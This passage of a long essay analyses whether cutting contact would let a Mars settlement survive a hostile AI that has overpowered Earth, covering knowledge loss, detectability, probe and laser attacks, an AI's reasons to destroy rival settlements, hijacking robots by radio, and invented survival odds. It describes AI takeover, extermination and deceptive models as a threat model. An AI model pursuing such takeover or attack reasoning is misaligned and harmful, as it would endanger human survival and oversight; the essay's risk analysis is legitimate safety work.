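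Laboratory experiments mostly support Henrich. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* (Derex and Mesoudi, 2020) counts five that found an effect of group size. In one, groups of two to 16 people learned to design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and the designs deteriorated less in the larger groups. But in the paper-plane experiment reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), the smallest groups improved most. Derex and Mesoudi, who also signed the reply to Vaesen, object that the participants couldn't choose whom to copy and had to give each earlier participant equal time.

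None of these experiments involved anything like a life-support system, and the result may not carry over to one. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* that population size matters much less if complexity is defined as how much a thing's parts depend on one another, a definition that reasonably fits an air recycler.

Tasmania may therefore be a bad example, and Henrich's equation can't give a minimum population for Mars. His more basic point still holds, that some knowledge is usually lost in teaching and somebody has to make up the loss. The relevant population is everyone who shares knowledge, which could be billions of people for a settlement in touch with Earth. Cutting communications would reduce it to the settlement's own population within a day.

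Any one trade would have even fewer learners. With 800 learners, a skill holds steady at an $\alpha/\beta$ of up to 7.3, but with ten apprentice welders the limit is 2.9. Vaesen and colleagues point out that specialists can partly compensate by practising more, so long hours of training would help. So would contact with other isolated settlements, since Derex and Mesoudi report that, in models, exchange between groups works much like a larger population. But that contact would give anything that had deceived one settlement a way to reach the rest.

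### What an archive can save

The Tasmanians had no writing, whereas settlers could take a library. In Henrich's model, losses build up because each generation copies the one before. If every generation learned from the same perfect instructions instead, its average skill would fall about $\alpha - 0.577\beta$ short of the level they describe, and the shortfall wouldn't grow. This would be a large improvement if the instructions were complete and people could follow them.

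A settlement could store a copy of humanity's recorded knowledge without running out of space. Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022), in *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, propose a store on the Moon that would help settlers rebuild civilisation after a disaster on Earth. They estimate that 30 million books and 84.5 million journal articles would take up about 145 terabytes, which would fit on five or six of today's largest hard drives. Films would add 1,080 terabytes, and the genomes of known species would add 8,700 terabytes.

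Ezell and colleagues would also keep the store up to date by laser, and cite a rate of 622 million bits per second from a 2013 NASA experiment. That was the rate from lunar orbit down to Earth. The uplink carried only 20 million, though that is still nearly twice the rate needed for all the new books, articles and films in their estimates. They have wars, pandemics, eruptions and asteroids in mind, and for those a live link is harmless. Settlers hiding from an AI would refuse a constant stream of data from Earth, so they would have to make do with what they had stored before the cut-off.

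Books also leave out much of what skilled workers know. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge this and want curators to seek out "previously unwritten descriptions of technical processes". But workers can't describe a step they don't know they are taking. In the 2000s the United States tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, but it had kept few records from the 1980s and nearly all the experts had left. Engineers eventually rebuilt the process, but the product was faulty. The original material had worked partly because of an impurity that nobody had known was important, and modern cleaning methods removed it. The United States took years to discover this, even with its wealth and national laboratories.

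An archive on hard drives would last only as long as the settlers could replace the drives. Microfilm would last much longer, and the settlers could read it with only a lamp and a lens. A local AI could help apprentices find and understand the right page, if the settlers trusted one.

Ezell and colleagues make no claim that a record is enough. Recovery would still depend on whether the settlement could support itself.

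### Who would pay for self-sufficiency?

In *Security Among The Stars*, Lankhof describes a trade-off between a settlement's economic viability and its existential security. A town usually prospers by making a few things well and buying the rest, but a secure settlement has to make nearly everything itself, in quantities too small to be efficient. Suppose setting up production of a certain bearing takes 20,000 hours of work. Setup would take 400 hours per bearing for a settlement that needs 50, compared with just over a minute per bearing for a factory on Earth that makes a million.

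Isolation would also remove most of a settlement's income. One reader of Lankhof's summary suggested that settlers could earn a living from low-gravity research, web development and art. They would send nearly all of this work to customers by radio. A settlement that planned to cut its links might therefore have trouble attracting investors. Settlers who had grown rich through those links would also be reluctant to give them up.

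Lankhof expects curiosity, pride, profit and national rivalry to drive settlement far more than fear of extinction, so he wants people who worry about extinction to influence the plans early. To prepare a settlement for isolation, they would have to persuade its founders to run unprofitable factories for decades before anyone needed them. Governments on Earth subsidise farms and steelworks for similar reasons, but they have taxpayers to fund the subsidies.

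### Falling behind Earth

Even a settlement that lost no knowledge or industry would discover very little. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) argue in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* that if useful inventions are rare, small isolated societies will produce few of them. Earth has roughly nine million researchers, a little over one for every thousand people. At the same rate, a settlement of 10,000 would have about a dozen to cover everything from crop diseases to cancer. Even with ten times as many, it would have fewer than a large university.

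Settlers would have whatever medical treatments existed at the cut-off, but bacteria would keep evolving resistance to the stored antibiotics. The settlers would also lose immunity to diseases that no longer reached them. When measles returned to the Faroe Islands in 1846 after 65 years, it infected about 6,000 of the nearly 7,800 inhabitants. Vaccines could prevent such an outbreak if the settlers could still make them and no new disease had appeared on Earth in the meantime.

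The settlement's computer security would also become outdated. A digital signature that nobody could forge when the settlement cut its links with Earth might be easy to forge 50 years later, and the settlers might never hear that someone had found out how. An old signature system would therefore be a poor way to check whether a message from Earth was genuine.

Falling behind can leave a country unable to defend itself, as happened to Japan. From the 1630s its rulers kept out nearly all Europeans except Dutch traders at Nagasaki. Japan had around 30 million people and a lively culture, and its scholars followed Western medicine through Dutch books. Yet when American steam warships arrived in 1853, it had nothing to match them, and it signed a treaty on American terms the next year. It caught up within a few decades by buying foreign machines and hiring foreign engineers. A settlement would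 have far fewer people and, if Earth was hostile, nobody to buy from.

How much falling behind matters depends on who controls Earth. An AI that had overpowered eight billion people would probably outclass a settlement of 10,000 even if the settlers had kept up with Earth's research. Falling behind would matter more if the AI never took over and the settlers eventually had to deal with a much stronger human government, which could easily bully them.

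In *Rationale for METI*, Zaitsev (2011) argues for sending messages to other civilisations and predicts that a civilisation that isolates itself will die of "apathy". He offers no evidence for this prediction, and Japan's two centuries of seclusion are a counterexample.

### Could the settlers live more simply?

A community that gave up advanced technology would need fewer specialists, have less knowledge to preserve and own fewer computers for an AI to attack. Matthew Rendall thought some settlements might survive for a long time this way. The idea is sound on Earth, where people have lived without electricity for nearly all of history.

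The calculation behind the figure of 110 comes closest to a plan for doing it on Mars. In it, settlers grow food in soil under glass, with mirrors to add sunlight, so they need no electric lamps. They filter water naturally and do without computers and robots. They might accept thinner shielding to let in daylight, though the extra radiation would shorten their lives by perhaps three to five years.

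They still need factories. Their oxygen comes from a machine that splits water. The air in the dome is 80% oxygen at about a third of Earth's pressure, so fires would spread faster than in ordinary air. They have to replace their solar cells about every 15 years and sew airtight spacesuits. The calculation describes making either without modern tools as difficult, but assumes that the settlers manage it. Nobody has yet made a working solar cell or spacesuit from Martian materials by any method.

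Settlers on Mars would need advanced machinery for air, power and pressure, but they could sensibly give up robots, screens and most chips. They could control their pumps with switches and relays that a small workshop could repair. This might reduce the number of specialists they need from a million to thousands, although nobody has made the list of skills needed to determine the number.

The settlers would also have to stop simplifying their technology while they could still make the equipment that keeps them alive. If the Tasmanians did lose tools, the ones they kept still fed them for thousands of years. Settlers on Mars who slowly forgot how to make their equipment would run out of air long before their way of life became that simple.

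## Would isolation stop an AI that can build spacecraft?

Rendall's case for isolation relies on settlers refusing to receive what Earth sends. Physical pursuit, meaning an attack by spacecraft, probes or beams, doesn't require their cooperation. A reader raised this objection under *Space settlement and the time of perils* and added that an automated killer probe is far easier to send than a colony. That is right, because a probe needs no air or food, and it doesn't have to slow down if it is meant to crash.

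Some people who worry about AI therefore dismiss space settlement as a protection. In a short debate in Arbital's *Establishing a permanent off-Earth colony*, one contributor wrote that a colony would be about as useful against AI as "a warm scarf", and another said they hadn't heard significant disagreement. But agreement among a few commenters is weak evidence. An AI that could reach a settlement might have no reason to, and the settlers might be able to stop what it sent.

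### Silence doesn't hide a settlement

Switching off the radios would not make a settlement on Mars hard to find, because ships from Earth would have carried the settlers there and computers on Earth would hold the maps.

The settlement would also give off nearly all the power it used as heat. If 10,000 settlers used 20 kilowatts each, that would come to 200 megawatts. Mars itself radiates about 80 million times as much, so a telescope on Earth that measured only the planet as a whole would not detect the settlement. A camera orbiting Mars could detect it much more easily, because the settlement's heat, spread over a square kilometre, would be about twice what the cold ground gives off at night. NASA's Mars Odyssey orbiter has long been mapping the ground's heat in patches 100 metres across.

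A habitat in open space would have no warm planet behind it and could lose heat only by radiating it. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) gives a figure of about 13,000 square feet of cooling panel for each megawatt of computing. At that rate, the same 200 megawatts would need 24 hectares of panels. By a rough calculation, the James Webb Space Telescope could detect their glow from as far as Neptune within a few hours if its operators knew where to point it. The settlers could turn the panels edge-on to Earth, but this would stop working once the AI had telescopes elsewhere in the solar system.

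Searching the whole sky would be much harder than checking a known position. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, considers whether one civilisation would attack another to prevent a future threat. He argues that an attacker would have trouble finding every habitat, and that small self-sufficient ones in the outer reaches of a planetary system might survive the first strike. So a small group that left without telling anyone its destination might stay hidden, though a town on Mars could not.

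### Why would an AI bother?

Rendall thinks physical pursuit is unlikely. He accepts that people or a misaligned superintelligence might conceivably decide to wipe out or conquer "hermit settlements", but thinks they would need "a strange set of motives".

His critic answered with the example of the Sentinelese, a people who live on a small island in the Indian Ocean and drive off visitors. An AI that wiped out humanity on Earth would have killed them too, even though it has no more obvious reason to kill them than to kill settlers on Pluto. Many of the explanations for killing them, such as a drive to turn all available resources into computing power, would also give it a reason to attack Pluto.

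This is a good reply if the AI kills the islanders on purpose. But they could also die as a side effect, because they share an atmosphere and an ocean with everyone else. For example, the AI's factories could overheat the planet or poison the air. Settlers on Mars would be safe from such side effects, at least at first.

An AI that was indifferent to people might therefore leave a distant settlement alone for as long as its own activity stayed near Earth. *But why would the AI kill us?* rejects the hope that an AI would care just enough about people to spare them, arguing that making it care even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it fully. Distant settlers would not need the AI to care about them as long as it did not need their planet.

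An AI seeking materials and energy would eventually need more than Earth could supply. Korhonen argues that for a spacefaring civilisation, asteroids and giant planets may be more attractive than inhabited inner planets. By the same reasoning, a town on Mars would be a fairly low priority for an AI from Earth. How long this protected the town would depend on how fast the AI's industry grew. If the AI began with one terawatt of solar power in space, about a twentieth of what humanity uses now, and doubled it every year, it could collect half the Sun's output after about 47 years. If it doubled every ten years, that would take almost five centuries. In either case, the settlers might lose their sunlight even if the AI never targeted them.

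An AI that wanted to remove possible rivals would have a reason to act much sooner. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing people sounds much easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building a competing superintelligence, and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Let $p$ be the chance that the settlement would one day produce a serious rival, $L$ what the AI would lose if it did, and $C$ the cost of an attack that was sure to prevent it. Attacking is worthwhile for the AI when

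$$p\,L > C$$

If the AI stood to lose the whole solar system to a rival, and an attack used a billionth of the solar system's resources, a one-in-a-billion chance of a rival would be enough to justify the attack.

Korhonen points out that destroying a civilisation that could never be a threat brings the attacker no security. A settlement might therefore be safer without powerful AI or long-range rockets. But a community that could survive on Mars would have engineers who could build them later, and a hostile AI would have trouble ruling this out, especially if the settlers answered no messages. The AI might watch the settlement instead of attacking right away. Monitoring one town would be easier than monitoring eight billion people. A few satellites could do it, and the AI could wait to attack until it saw signs of a threat.

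People directing an AI might have more ordinary motives. A government on Earth might want to recover what it had spent on the settlement or to capture opponents who had fled there. Rendall notes that an attacker might aim at conquest, which could cause enormous suffering without making humanity extinct. He also argues that distance removes reasons to fight, because distant societies have little to do with each other. Bolivia and Bhutan, for example, don't go to war.

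His comparison with Europe and the Americas supports the opposite conclusion. War between them was once pointless because neither side could reach the other, and once Europeans could cross the ocean, they conquered most of the Americas. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, in the South Pacific, had lived in isolation for centuries and had renounced war. In 1835 about 900 Māori from New Zealand arrived on a European ship, killed some 300 of them and enslaved the rest. *Precedents for the unprecedented* adds the example of the European division of Africa, in which stronger states used weaker societies for their own ends. But those invaders wanted land, labour or resources, and a struggling town on Mars would have little worth taking.

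### Probes and beams

Distance would delay an attacker but not stop it. A trip to Mars takes about six months, according to Universe Today's *SpaceX Makes a Huge Pivot, Wants to Build on the Moon Instead*. Rendall's critic observed that a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in ten years, and NASA's New Horizons probe did it in nine and a half. An AI that no longer faced any threat on Earth could wait that long.

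An attacker could use the spacecraft itself as a weapon. A 100-tonne spacecraft that reached Mars at 7 kilometres per second without braking would carry as much energy as about 600 tonnes of TNT. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist who opposes large-scale space settlement, warns that attackers could also steer asteroids into their targets. The Space Review published a reply arguing that asteroids are far inferior to nuclear bombs as weapons. But an AI that controlled Earth could attack the settlers with nuclear bombs.

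How much warning they got would depend on the speed of the craft and how far away they noticed it:

| Speed of the attack | Warning if noticed 1 million km away | Warning if noticed 100 million km away |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/s, like many present-day probes | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 100 km/s | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 12% of the speed of light | 28 seconds | 46 minutes |
| Beam of light | None | None |

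Korhonen estimates that a telescope with sensors as good as Hubble's might detect the heat of a large interstellar probe, flying at 12% of the speed of light, 12 to 24 hours before it arrived. The estimate doesn't apply well to a slower craft, which would take much longer to cover the same distance but could coast with its engine off and be much colder. However, isolation would make an intruder easier to recognise, because a settlement that accepted no ships could treat any approaching spacecraft as hostile. A telescope that only watches the sky would add almost no risk of infection.

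A beam gives no warning because nothing can overtake it. Deudney suggests that giant lasers might deliver destructive energy across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth, though he adds that the greater distances farther out would rule out anything close to an instant strike. Distance also weakens a beam by spreading it. A laser of wavelength $\lambda$ with a mirror of diameter $D$ makes a spot at distance $d$ roughly

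$$w \approx \frac{2.44\,\lambda\,d}{D}$$

wide. With infrared light ($\lambda$ = one micrometre) and a ten-metre mirror, the spot would be 14 kilometres across when Mars is nearest. Heating all of it with a megawatt per square metre, about 1,700 times normal sunlight there, would take some 145 terawatts, seven times what humanity uses. A mirror a kilometre wide would shrink the spot to 136 metres and the power to about 15 gigawatts, the output of roughly 15 large power stations. At Neptune even that mirror would need nearly 90 terawatts.

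Another reader of Rendall's essay cited an estimate that lasers work against targets that can react only within about one light-second, which is less than the distance to the Moon. That limit doesn't apply to a town on Mars, because the town can't dodge as a spaceship can and an attacker could calculate its position years ahead. The reader suggested protecting key targets with a comparatively small mirror. Living underground would also help, but the settlers' solar panels and cooling panels would have to stay on the surface.

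### Could the settlers defend themselves?

Rendall thinks distance might favour the defence. An attacker would have to project power across millions of kilometres, while settlers who saw a probe coming would be fighting at home. He adds that most international relations scholars who find the idea of an offence-defence balance useful think it usually favours defence. But those scholars study wars between states, where the attacker often wants to take and hold territory. An AI trying only to destroy the settlement would have a much easier job.

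A Mars settlement would also be fragile, because a hole in a wall that would only let in a draught on Earth could kill everyone in the room. If the settlers could stop 90% of incoming probes, there would be a 65% chance that at least one out of ten got through, and a 99.5% chance that at least one out of 50 did. Separate underground sections with their own air would keep a single hit from killing everyone, but the AI could send more probes at the next launch date.

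These numbers depend on how much each side could spend. Earth has 800,000 times as many people as a settlement of 10,000. Assuming the same industrial output per person, an AI that spent a thousandth of Earth's output on the attack would still be spending 800 times the settlement's total output. Even if the settlers spent everything they had, they could keep up only if stopping a probe cost at most 1/800 as much as sending one. Distance might give them an advantage over an equal opponent, but hardly one that large.

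Korhonen's main argument is that the risk of retaliation would deter an attack. To escape punishment, the attacker has to identify the right targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victims' ability to strike back, and avoid provoking any other civilisation. With a 95% chance of success at each step, the chance of being attacked in return is

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 18.5\%$$

and with 90% it is about 34%. Much of his reasoning does not carry over to Mars. He has in mind civilisations at least 200 light years apart, which would see each other as they were centuries ago, whereas an AI on Earth would see Mars as it was at most 22 minutes ago and could send a second wave after checking the results of the first. If it were 99.9% sure of each step, the risk would fall to 0.4%. The settlers would also have to threaten serious harm to an opponent that might have copies all over the Earth.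 Deterrence could still work against a human government, which would have cities to lose.

Korhonen's point about survivors applies better to AI. An attacker that wants to prevent a future rival only delays it if some victims survive. Korhonen writes that 5,000 survivors growing at 1% a year could reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. That would actually take about 1,400 years at 1%, or about 700 at 2%, but both are short for an attacker planning for millions of years. A cautious AI might conclude that attacking isn't worth the trouble, or that it should keep attacking until nobody was left.

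Rendall concedes that the advantage of defence would disappear if a settlement returned to pre-modern conditions. Its people might never see the probe coming. They would also be no threat to anyone, so they would have to hope the AI attacked only rivals. A Martian settlement that ran its pumps with switches and relays could keep a telescope, but without computers it would struggle to guide an interceptor.

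Physical pursuit also weakens the argument that many settlements are safer than one. In the earlier example, ten settlements had a 65% chance that at least one escaped an AI that could travel only as information. Suppose the AI also has a 50% chance of pursuing people through space, and that if it does, it finds and destroys every settlement. The chance that anyone escapes falls to about 33%, and more settlements could never raise it above 50%, because they all face the same AI and none would survive its pursuit.

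### AI-operated industry in space

An AI that overpowered humanity today would struggle to send spacecraft after settlers, because people build, fuel and launch every rocket. It would have to keep those people alive and under its control, or kill them and wait until machines could do their work. That might delay it by years. But companies are planning space industries that would need far fewer people, and some would be closer to Mars.

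The first step is AI computing in orbit. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission approved Starmind, SpaceX's plan for up to one million data-centre satellites, despite objections about collisions and debris, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports that each satellite would have up to 250 kilowatts of solar power. A million of them would have 250 gigawatts at peak, more than twice the average power the International Energy Agency expects all data centres to use in 2030.

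None of the Starmind satellites is in orbit yet. Musk said in August that the first would launch in the last quarter of 2027, with "significant scale in 2028", according to Insider.gr's *Οι πρώτοι AI δορυφόροι της SpaceX με τσιπ της Nvidia θα εκτοξευθούν* (2026). The licence gives SpaceX until November 2033 to launch the first one. UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the later deadlines as 100,000 satellites by November 2035 and all one million by November 2040. If SpaceX only just met the 2035 deadline, it would have to launch almost 500 satellites a day for the next five years to meet the last one. Amazon, a competitor, called SpaceX's effort "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan". Google launched a test satellite for a similar network in October 2026, and Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 satellites.

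These satellites would orbit no more than about 1,000 kilometres above the Earth, so they would not bring an AI closer to Mars. The rockets that launched them matter more, because a fleet able to launch hundreds of satellites a day could also send a lot of cargo to other planets. SpaceX's Starship, the rocket meant for this work, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, though the company cut the flight short for safety, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, judged in October that Starship still had to demonstrate major capabilities before it could fly full missions to the Moon and Mars.

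SpaceX also wants robots to build satellites on the Moon. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*, reports that Musk gave no details of the robot workforce, though he is presumably counting on Optimus, a humanoid robot made by his car company, Tesla. Kovac (2026), in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, notes that Musk's timelines often slip, but quotes a professor of construction science who thinks lunar manufacturing is reasonable. NASA plans to complete a permanent Moon base, with a nuclear reactor, by 2032.

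The factories would launch their products with a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that throws cargo into space without rocket fuel. The Moon's weak gravity makes this practical, since leaving it takes less than a twentieth of the energy per kilogram needed to leave Earth. According to David's *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon*, researchers who built prototypes from the 1970s onwards believed that a track several kilometres long could launch 600,000 tons a year. Musk has spoken of sending up to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space every year and using a "non-trivial percentage" of the Sun's power. Adding 1,000 terawatts a year, reaching even 1% would take nearly four billion years, so the claim makes sense only if the factories also build more factories. That growth would be the most dangerous kind for a settlement, because an AI that took over the factories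 could keep expanding without any people.

In February 2026 Musk put a lunar city ahead of one on Mars, saying the lunar city could take less than ten years and the Martian one would take more than 20. NDTV's *Moon Before Mars?* reports that he expected work on the Martian city to begin in five to seven years, and that the lunar city would use autonomous robots to build with little human help. SpaceX also intends to send some Optimus robots to Mars to prepare for settlers.

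If robots reached Mars before the settlers or with them, an AI might not have to send a spacecraft on the six-month journey from Earth. It could take control of the robots through their radios, even if the settlers had switched off their own, and drive them to the settlement. AI computers in orbit around Mars would also remove the signal delay from Earth, so an attacker could watch the settlement and respond within a fraction of a second.

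Distance would protect the settlers only if they also cut off every machine near them, whoever owned it. They could disable the robots in their town and any they could reach by rover. A factory on the far side of the planet or a satellite overhead would be much harder to disable, and trying to destroy it might give the AI a reason to attack.

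## Would isolation raise or lower the odds of survival?

Isolation would keep some dangers out of a settlement but create new ones. People on Earth could no longer see what the settlers were building, and the settlers would have to manage without Earth's help. Nobody knows how large these effects would be, but a small calculation with invented numbers can show which of them matter most, and to whom.

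### An AI built in the settlement

Settlers who had cut themselves off from a misaligned AI on Earth might build another one on Mars. They would be very short of skilled people, so an AI that could diagnose faults or design drugs would be worth more to them than to almost anyone on Earth, but they would have fewer people to check it. If a laboratory on Earth found that a common training method produced deceptive models, the settlers would never hear about it and might keep using the method.

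At first the settlers would probably only modify AI models they had brought, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips. A ban on building powerful AI might also be easier to enforce than a ban on listening to Earth, because a large data centre would use a noticeable share of the settlement's electricity, while a settler could hide a one-metre dish behind a hill. This protection would weaken as the settlement grew, or if capable AI needed fewer chips.

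Matthew Rendall proposes in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that some settlements could use a superintelligence to guard their isolation. This would put the same kind of danger inside the settlement. The guard would have to read the hostile AI's messages, recognise tricks that would fool people, and stop any settler who tried to listen. If its goals turned out to be wrong, nobody could call for help, because it would already control the radios.

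### More settlements, more places for a disaster to start

A misaligned AI built on Mars could spread beyond it. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) argues that such dangers grow with the number of independent societies. The essay considers disasters that could start in one star system and spread through the galaxy, such as self-replicating machines and superintelligent AI. If each society has even a tiny chance of starting one, then given enough societies and time, one of them almost certainly will.

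Toby Ord took this further in two comments under JordanStone's essay. He argued that each extra planet is another place where a danger that reaches all of them can start. In his model, each planet has a chance $p$ per century of destroying only itself and a chance $w$ of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle the planets that failed, so humanity dies out only if all $n$ planets fail in the same century or one of them destroys the rest. The risk per century is

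$$1 - (1-w)^n\,(1-p^n) \approx p^n + n\,w$$

Ord set $p$ at 10% and $w$ at one in a million, and stressed that the numbers were arbitrary. With these values, the risk falls from about 10% with one planet to about 1% with two, and is lowest with six, at seven in a million. Beyond six, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk reaches 63%.

For AI, one in a million may be far too low. If $w$ were 1%, two planets would be safest, with a risk of about 3% per century. Ten planets would have a risk of 9.6%, only slightly lower than the 10.9% for one.

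Isolation makes both parts of Ord's sum worse. He suspects that $w$ applies to each separately governed society rather than each person, because a well-run planet is less reckless than its most reckless citizen. If so, two planets with common laws and inspectors might count as one source of danger, and cutting communications between them would make them two. Resettling a failed settlement also requires contact. If six settlements each have a 10% chance of failing per century and the survivors always resettle the failed ones, the chance that local failures wipe out all six within 1,000 years is about 0.001%. Without resettlement, it is about 7.6%.

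In a follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, JordanStone (2026) considers separation as a defence. Populations that couldn't communicate or trade couldn't pass a dangerous idea to one another, though they might each arrive at it independently. Settlers working from the same textbooks and stored models as Earth could likewise repeat Earth's mistake with AI without receiving any message. JordanStone concludes that there is an optimal number of independent colonies, enough to survive local disasters but few enough for somebody to coordinate or monitor them. The essay gives no figure, because the answer depends on unknowns such as how fast the values of isolated colonies drift apart. Nobody could monitor an isolated settlement, so it would add to the risk that the limit on colony numbers is meant to control.

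Commenters on the 2025 essay raised good objections. Lukas Finnveden guessed that defence would usually win, because an advanced society could find and destroy hostile machines before they became too strong. Another commenter, Buck, expected people to send AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law. This might work for settlers who trusted Earth's AI, but people hiding from it could hardly accept one.

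Michael St. Jules objected to treating the chances as independent. If there is a 50% chance that no AI could ever overpower a prepared planet from a distance, the total risk from such an attack cannot exceed 50%, however many settlements there are. JordanStone puts the probability that some disaster could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day".

All these arguments concern civilisations much larger than a town on Mars. An AI trained by 10,000 settlers would compete poorly with Earth's industry, so $w$ would probably be tiny at first. $w$ would matter more after centuries of growth, by which time Earth might know nothing about what the settlers could do.

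### Would silence provoke a first strike?

*Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* (Remmelt, 2023) presents Forrest Landry's argument that a settlement on Mars would end in war. Landry thinks slow communication would make the cultures and technology of Earth and Mars diverge until neither planet could keep track of the other's weapons. Each would know only that the other could destroy it without warning. He concludes that one of them will "for sure" attack first. In the discussion, he gives a timescale of up to about 1,000 years.

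The commenter Larks replied that letters between Britain and Australia once took months, yet Australians showed no wish to attack Britain. Larks added that people on Mars could watch the same news as people on Earth, study there and admit weapons inspectors. Landry answered that modern technology changes societies much faster, and that no colony then could have annihilated its mother country. Another commenter, Daniel_Eth, doubted nearly every step of Landry's argument, saying, for instance, that one planet might have good enough technology to watch the other. A third, JWS, objected mainly to Landry's certainty, because predicting the distant future would require predicting the growth of human knowledge.

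In a discussion of *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* on the forum LessWrong, one reader noted that news of a public invention on Earth or Mars would reach the other planet within 22 minutes, and news of a secret one would arrive within 22 minutes of a spy discovering it.

These replies work well against Landry's argument as he states it, because two planets in regular contact would have many ways to learn about each other. Cutting communications would remove almost all of them. The planets would share no news and exchange no students or inspectors, and a spy on Mars would need a hidden transmitter. Landry's claim that war is certain would still be unjustified, but mutual ignorance would become a much more serious problem.

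Suspicion might be strongest over AI. *To MAIM or not to MAIM* argues that the race to develop AI gives competitors more reason to strike first at one another's AI infrastructure. A government on Earth that feared a secret data centre on Mars could not easily rule one out. The settlers could misjudge Earth too, and might fire on a rescue ship if they treated every approaching spacecraft as hostile.

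A settlement could reduce this danger by sending information to Earth without receiving any. It could broadcast its power use and pictures of its buildings, or let Earth's satellites photograph it. Earth would then have some evidence that the settlers weren't preparing an attack, though a hostile AI would get the same information.

The LessWrong readers also disagreed about whether striking first would be worthwhile. Some argued that defenders would see an attack coming days or months ahead. Another replied that a single ship could release thousands of nuclear weapons among decoys, timed to arrive together, or drop capsules of a contagious virus into Earth's atmosphere. The first side answered that a fast ship would be hard to hide, because reaching high speed takes so much energy.

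*Colder Wars*, an essay on war between star systems, argues that the threat of retaliation wouldn't deter attacks in space because victims couldn't tell who had attacked them. An attacker could divert a comet from the outer part of the victim's own system. The essay also lists advantages for defenders, such as deep shelters and room for huge lasers, and describes the balance as unclear. The problem of identifying the attacker barely applies to Earth and one settlement, since each would have only one suspect. It would matter more with ten silent settlements, because the others might want to punish an attacker but would have no shared tracking data to identify it.

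Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, similarly fears that settlers around other stars might drift apart from their home civilisation and return after millions of years to destroy it. He judges this danger greater than that of keeping everyone in one place, because astronomical disasters are predictable and the development of civilisations is not. That doesn't follow, since an unpredictable danger can still be small. But he is right that settlers would have no obligation to stay in touch, and cutting communications could separate neighbours within the solar system as thoroughly as light years would.

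### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a settlement has to decide whether to stay connected or isolate itself for one period, say a century. Every probability in this table is invented:

| Event | Connected | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile AI kills everyone on Earth | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In that case, it destroys the settlement through the links | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| In that case, it destroys the settlement by physical pursuit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
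| Local failure destroys the settlement while Earth is safe | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Local failure destroys the settlement after Earth has fallen | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The 0.3 allows for leaks such as smuggled receivers and compromised equipment. Local failure covers breakdowns, disease and lost skills, which are more dangerous without Earth's help. The calculation treats these dangers as independent.

If Earth stays safe, a connected settlement only has to avoid local failure, which it does with probability 0.95. If Earth falls, it has to escape attack through the links (0.1), escape pursuit (0.5) and then survive without help (0.8). Multiplying these gives 0.04, or 4%. Its overall chance of survival is

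$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.04 = 0.855 + 0.004 = 0.859$$

An isolated settlement survives with probability 0.8 if Earth stays safe. If Earth falls, its chance is $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.28$, so overall it survives with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.28 = 0.72 + 0.028 = 0.748$$

Isolation therefore raises the settlement's chance of outliving Earth in a disaster from 4% to 28%. But it lowers the overall chance of survival from 85.9% to 74.8%, because the settlers lose Earth's help in every case, while the disaster happens in only one case in ten.

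Isolation makes the settlement less likely to survive, but it reduces the risk of human extinction by a quarter. With only one settlement, humanity dies out if Earth falls and the settlement fails too. The chance of this is $0.1 \times 0.96 = 9.6\%$ if the settlement is connected and $0.1 \times 0.72 = 7.2\%$ if it is isolated.

### Which numbers matter most

The next table changes one probability at a time. "Local failure" here means failure without Earth's help. The connected settlement's figure stays at 5%.

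| Assumption | Connected settlement survives | Isolated settlement survives | Extinction risk if connected | Extinction risk if isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 85.9% | 74.8% | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| No pursuit | 86.3% | 77.6% | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| 90% chance of pursuit | 85.6% | 72.6% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| 5% chance of local failure | 86.0% | 88.8% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| 40% chance of local failure | 85.8% | 56.1% | 9.7% | 7.9% |

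Local failure matters most to the settlers. Isolation improves their chances only if it raises the risk of local failure from 5% to no more than about 8%. Pursuit makes little difference, and they would be safer connected even if there were no pursuit.

Extinction risk depends more on whether the AI hunts down survivors than on the rate of local failure. If the AI almost always hunts them down, isolation barely helps, but even a 40% rate of local failure leaves three-quarters of the original reduction in extinction risk.

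A locally built AI could reverse the result for humanity. Let $a$ be the chance that an isolated settlement builds an AI that destroys it, and $b$ the chance that this AI then overpowers Earth as well. Assume that a connected settlement avoids the danger because experts on Earth check its work. The extinction risk with isolation becomes

$$a\,(0.1 + 0.9\,b) + (1-a) \times 0.072$$

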